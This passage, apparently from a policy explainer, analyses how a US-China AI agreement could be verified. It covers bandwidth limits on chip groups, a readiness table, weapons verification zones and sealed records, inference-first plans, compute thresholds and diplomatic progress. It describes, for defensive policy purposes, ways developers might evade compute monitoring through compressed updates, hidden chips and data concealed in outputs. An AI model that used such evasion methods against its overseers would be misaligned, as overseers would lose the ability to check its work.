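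Ruling out a large training run is much harder. One of their more promising ideas is to limit how much data can leave a small group of chips. Suppose 128 chips have fast connections to each other but a slow one to the outside. If each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second and each token takes four bytes, the group needs to send out only about one megabyte a second to answer users. Now suppose the developer tries to use many such groups to train a model with 100 billion weights. If each group has to send two bytes per weight after every training step, that is 200 gigabytes, which would take

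200 GB ÷ 1 MB per second = 200,000 seconds ≈ 2.3 days

Limiting how fast groups of chips can exchange data would make a large training run across them too slow to be practical, because the run has many thousands of steps and each exchange of updates would take about 55 hours. Inspectors could check the limit without seeing any code. But if the developer found a way to compress the updates a hundredfold, each exchange would take about 33 minutes, and further improvements might make the limit useless. The limit also wouldn't stop each group from training a small model on its own.

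Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions of the technology for authentic tests soon, but doubted that existing chips could withstand an attack by a state. *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that developing the ability to check highly sensitive computations may take a few years of intense work, including on data-centre security.

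The table applies these ratings to specific rules, given what engineers and evaluators had achieved by December 2026. The rules on readable reasoning and approved models come from a list by Cankaya.

| Rule | Evidence needed | Secrets exposed | Main mechanism | Readiness in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the other side of serious AI incidents | Reports, and signs of unreported incidents | Weaknesses in models and security | Communication channel; intelligence | Warnings possible now; concealment hard to detect |
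| Keep AI chips in declared places | Chip counts and supply records | Size and layout of sites | Inspectors, cameras and supply-chain tracking | Could start now at declared sites; hidden chips remain a problem |
| Stop all large training runs | Proof that large data centres are off | Few, if the machines stay off | Inspectors and satellites | Possible now at great cost, apart from hidden sites |
| Run only approved models, even inside the company | Identity of every model in use; no undeclared work | Weights and conversations | Network taps, reruns and compute accounting | Pilots of some parts |
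| Limit the size of training runs | Saved weights, training records and chip time | Training methods and data | Reruns of sampled training; chip checks | Laboratory tests; not ready between rivals |
| Keep models' reasoning readable | Model design and samples of reasoning | Architecture and research methods | Tests in a verification cluster | Design only |
| Test models for weapons risks before wide release | Test results, and proof that no other model is in wide use | Weights and dangerous test questions | Outside testers, plus checks of models in use | Tests work with willing companies; the full rule is not verifiable between rivals |
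| Limit the share of computing spent on capabilities research | Complete records of computing and its purpose | Research plans | Auditors inside companies | Could start with willing companies; accuracy untested |
| Protect weights to an agreed standard | Security controls and results of trial attacks | Weak points in the defences | Inspectors and hired attackers | Basic controls checkable now; resistance to states is not |
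| Keep AI from deciding when a weapon fires | Software and connections in each weapon | Military capabilities | Inspection of selected parts; sealed records | Very limited |

The easiest rules to verify are those that can be checked by counting physical objects and those that stop an activity altogether. It is harder to verify that ongoing secret computing stays within limits. Governments may therefore have to give up the most under the rules they could verify soonest.

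AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that states could avoid the wait for missing technology by giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. Scher and Thiergart agree that greater access can often make up for missing technology. OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies backed July's call for tools to pace AI development. Their support makes access to American companies more likely, but a government may still refuse a treaty because it requires so much access, as Coe and Vaynman argue.

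### Why weapons are the hardest case

In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. They set up no inspections, so each country has to rely on the other's word and its own intelligence gathering. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) recommends talks on military AI that build on this agreement.

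Checking a similar promise about drones would be even harder. A drone can recognise a vehicle with a small model on a cheap chip, so there may be no large data centre to find. Its owner can also change its behaviour without changing its appearance. The drone might need a human's permission to fire on the day of an inspection, and a software update that night could remove the requirement. The same update could reach all of a country's drones at once, and there might be thousands of them.

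Inspectors would also learn things that are useful in battle. If they see how a drone distinguishes tanks from lorries, their army may learn how to disguise its tanks. An AI company can protect its weights by having tests run in a guarded facility, but those tests would not show which software a drone carries once it is sent to the front. Harack and colleagues therefore expect verification of weapons to remain limited even after five years of work.

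CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes ways to inspect only part of a weapon. Suppose a treaty lets AI steer a drone but requires a human to decide when it fires. Inspectors would designate the systems that control firing as a *verification zone* and check that no AI can command them. The owner could keep the navigation and target-recognition software secret, as long as it had no path into the zone. Inspectors could also look for AI chips and trace which systems those chips control.

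Inspectors also need to make sure nothing changes after they leave. CSET suggests recording a hash of the approved software, which inspectors could compare with a hash of the software they find on a later visit. It also suggests attaching a sensor to measure the faint radiation that electronics give off while running code. A change in the radiation pattern could reveal that someone had altered the software.

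The verification zone is the most convincing part of this proposal, because inspectors would check what the rule covers. It works best if the firing system is physically separate. If the same processor steers the drone and controls its weapons, inspectors may have to examine much more of the software. The absence of an AI chip also proves little, since an ordinary processor can run a small model. The radiation sensor seems less promising, because legitimate updates would also change the pattern it measures, and few armies would let a rival attach a device to their weapons. CSET acknowledges that its ideas need more research to show whether they are technically and operationally practical.

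Another partial answer is to keep sealed records and open them only after an incident. The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a version of this in 2013. Each time a weapon was used, it would record what the operator saw and commanded. The owner would keep the record secret but give a hash of it to an international body. If someone later alleged that the weapon had attacked on its own, the owner would have to produce the record, and the hash would show whether anyone had altered it.

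Such a record reveals much less than routine inspection, and it still works if the software changes every week. But it would come too late to prevent the attack, and a state at war might refuse to open it. The owner could also forge a record before computing the hash, or never record the attack at all. Even a genuine record could not show that the person who pressed the button had time to understand what they were approving.

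### Should verified inference come before verified training?

Researchers disagree about which checks to build first for data centres. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July, sets out Plan A, under which countries would delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan would make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. According to Lui, it would initially permit only inference with approved models on monitored chips. States would verify training later. Lui warns against putting most effort into verifying inference.

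In *Introducing Plan A*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes how the monitoring would work. Most chips would be in declared sites where the other side's auditors could check the equipment, and other auditors in chip factories would make sure that new chips went to those sites. The United States could then be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were open to audit, and China could be similarly confident about American chips. Alexander says the technology could be ready in one to two years. He had recommended grants to organisations developing it, which suggests that he knows the field but also has a reason to be optimistic.

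One argument for starting with inference is that governments might be able to make training impractical without understanding it in detail. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, so that new weights disappear before a developer can move them to the machines that answer users. Another option is to rerun outputs so precisely that less than 0.01% of their capacity could carry hidden data. The post estimates that either measure would take about a year to install, and that developers would need at least another year to get around it, unless AI sped up the research. Governments would have about two years to build something better.

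The engineering may take longer. In an early test, Amodo apparently took about 24 hours to wipe one rack of chips and left more than 100 terabytes of memory unwiped. A system that has to wipe the memory every few minutes would need to be hundreds of times faster and leave almost none of it unwiped.

Lui warns, with good reason, against neglecting training, but doesn't reject verified inference or argue that training should come first. If governments built only tools for verifying inference, they would have no safe way to end a pause. They would have to keep banning training, even training they considered harmless, or allow it without being able to check it. A long ban would also put more pressure on the agreement, because companies and armies would want better models.

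Inference can also make AI more capable. A permitted model could design experiments, write better software for AI agents or generate training data for use after the pause. A Verifier might therefore confirm that every chip ran an approved model but miss that the Prover was preparing a much stronger one. Larsen is also looking for better limits on *distillation*, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another.

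### A treaty that relies on inspectors

A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would stop progress towards superintelligence until it can be made safe, perhaps for decades. A group of countries led by the United States and China would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and move large collections into monitored facilities. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips. Secure functions in the chips could later reduce the need for visits.

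The treaty sets three numerical limits:

- Training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring.
- Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s together outside a monitored facility.

The limits fit together quite well. If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need

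10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years

to reach the illegal level. The same chips could pass 10²² operations in about 18 days, however, so someone with a legal collection could easily do a run that should have had approval. And if a state secretly linked 100 such collections without losing efficiency, they could reach 10²⁴ operations in those same 18 days. The treaty therefore still needs intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.

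Both proposals would put most chips in places that the two sides can watch. Scher and colleagues would start with inspectors and strict limits, while Plan A depends more on new monitoring technology and would eventually allow more development. Inspectors could start sooner than the new technology, but they would see more, and the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would keep most frontier training illegal. They think it would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, although advances in AI could weaken it. They accept that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt it.

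Plan A could also make a collapse of the agreement more dangerous. Larsen cites Tom Davidson's criticism that the growing stock of chips under the plan is like "dry tinder". The chips would be doing permitted work, but a state that left the agreement could quickly switch them to AI research. The AI Futures Project estimates that a tenth as much computing power would make an AI-driven acceleration of research about six times slower, with a range of 3.5 to 8. By that estimate, if the stock grew tenfold during the agreement, a race after its collapse would be about six times faster. Limiting the number of chips would reduce this danger and be easier to verify, but would leave less computing power for medicine, business and other permitted uses.

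### Limits based on computing power

Many proposed rules use the amount of computation in a training run as a sign of how dangerous the model may be. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* gives two American examples. A presidential order, since rescinded, required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. California's frontier AI law uses computation and revenue thresholds to decide which companies must disclose information.

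Scher and colleagues point out that developers trained many near-frontier models with far less than 10²⁶ operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴, so a rule that applied only above 10²⁶ would not have covered it.

Their treaty sets its ban a hundred times lower, which would have covered DeepSeek-R1. But as algorithms and data improve, models trained with the same amount of computing become more capable, so that limit would weaken too. Suppose better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability to a sixth each year. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need

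10²⁶ ÷ 6³ ≈ 4.6 × 10²³ operations

after three years, and would then be below the treaty's ban. States could keep lowering the limit, but they would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips.

To address this problem, Scher and colleagues' treaty also restricts research into better algorithms. This makes the treaty more effective but much harder to verify, since much of that research needs only a handful of chips. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* describes another weakness. Limits on training don't stop developers from improving a model's answers by giving it more computing power while it works.

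If the AI Futures Project is right that having a tenth as much computing power would make research about six times slower, a limit on all the computing a company uses for research would probably stay useful for longer than a limit on any single training run. To check a limit on research computing, auditors would have to sort work by purpose, as in the disclosures Dean and Larsen propose. A limit on the total number of chips would not require this sorting. If governments care about a particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, they also need to test the models, however much computing went into them.

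### What the United States and China have agreed

So far, the United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of incidents. China announced the dialogue as an outcome of the May summit in Beijing, but Washington had issued no matching statement when Asia Society published *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The first exchange took place in September during trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

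President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two sides had agreed to establish a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, hold the next round in November and open a communication channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the White House refers to "Super Intelligence" and China to AI. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the difference doesn't mean that the Americans want to discuss only future superintelligence.

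In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US-China AI dialogue was meant to protect both countries from risks and prevent misunderstandings, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also said the two countries were still establishing the warning channel. It is unclear whether the exchange planned for November took place.

None of this requires either country to limit its AI or admit an inspector. The channel could still help with verification later, for instance by letting one side ask about a suspicious event before accusing the other of cheating. Each government would also begin to learn whether the other's warnings are prompt and accurate.

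On 24 November, the Safe AI Forum published Shih and colleagues' paper on verification. The paper describes how to turn broad goals into specific, checkable claims, and divides the methods into three complementary approaches. Oversight-based methods correspond roughly to inspections and audits by people, proof-based methods to using cryptography to prove statements about a computation, and infrastructure-based methods to building checks into chips and data centres.

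Verifying the weapons rule would probably take all three methods. A claim that every model in wide public use has passed an agreed test and hasn't changed since would be more useful than "We test our models", which is too vague to verify. Auditors could oversee the test, a proof could show that sampled answers came from the tested weights, and equipment in the data centre could check for undeclared work. Shih and colleagues also discuss how the two countries could develop such tools together, so that neither has to trust a finished product from the other. Their cooperation is evidence that experts from both countries can discuss verification in detail, but it doesn't commit either government to anything.

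### The case against an agreement

Sceptics doubt that the United States and China want the same thing. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of AI's benefits and the danger of letting authoritarian states build it first. A Chinese official could likewise regard a pause as a way to preserve the American lead. If each side thinks winning is safer than stopping, better inspections won't produce an agreement.

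Lifland and colleagues reply that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. On this view, both countries have an interest in a joint slowdown even if they remain rivals in everything else. An article published by Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, cites statements by the heads of AI laboratories as signs that the two countries are beginning to agree on the importance of AI safety. An offer by either government to accept limits on its own work would be stronger evidence.

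Hidden sites are a more practical objection. If a country owned the equivalent of 3 million H100s, an invented figure, and the other side could account for 98.5% of them, the equivalent of 45,000 would be unaccounted for. At the speed assumed above, those chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 64 days, if the country could power and connect them unnoticed. Supporters of Plan A can reply that such a project would still fall behind the declared ones, but that offers little reassurance in an agreement about weapons. Larsen says the Plan A team's members had different intuitions about covert projects and that their estimates remain very uncertain.

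Finally, a government could abuse the powers it needs to monitor AI. To enforce the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, it would have to know who owns large numbers of chips, what those chips are doing and which researchers are working on forbidden subjects. It could use the same information to watch political opponents, favour certain companies or suppress research that has nothing to do with superintelligence. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, though they think the present race creates more. Exempting small collections of chips would keep most computer owners out of the system. The restrictions on research are more troubling because they would apply even to people who own no AI chips. A government could investigate a researcher just by claiming that an idea was dangerous.
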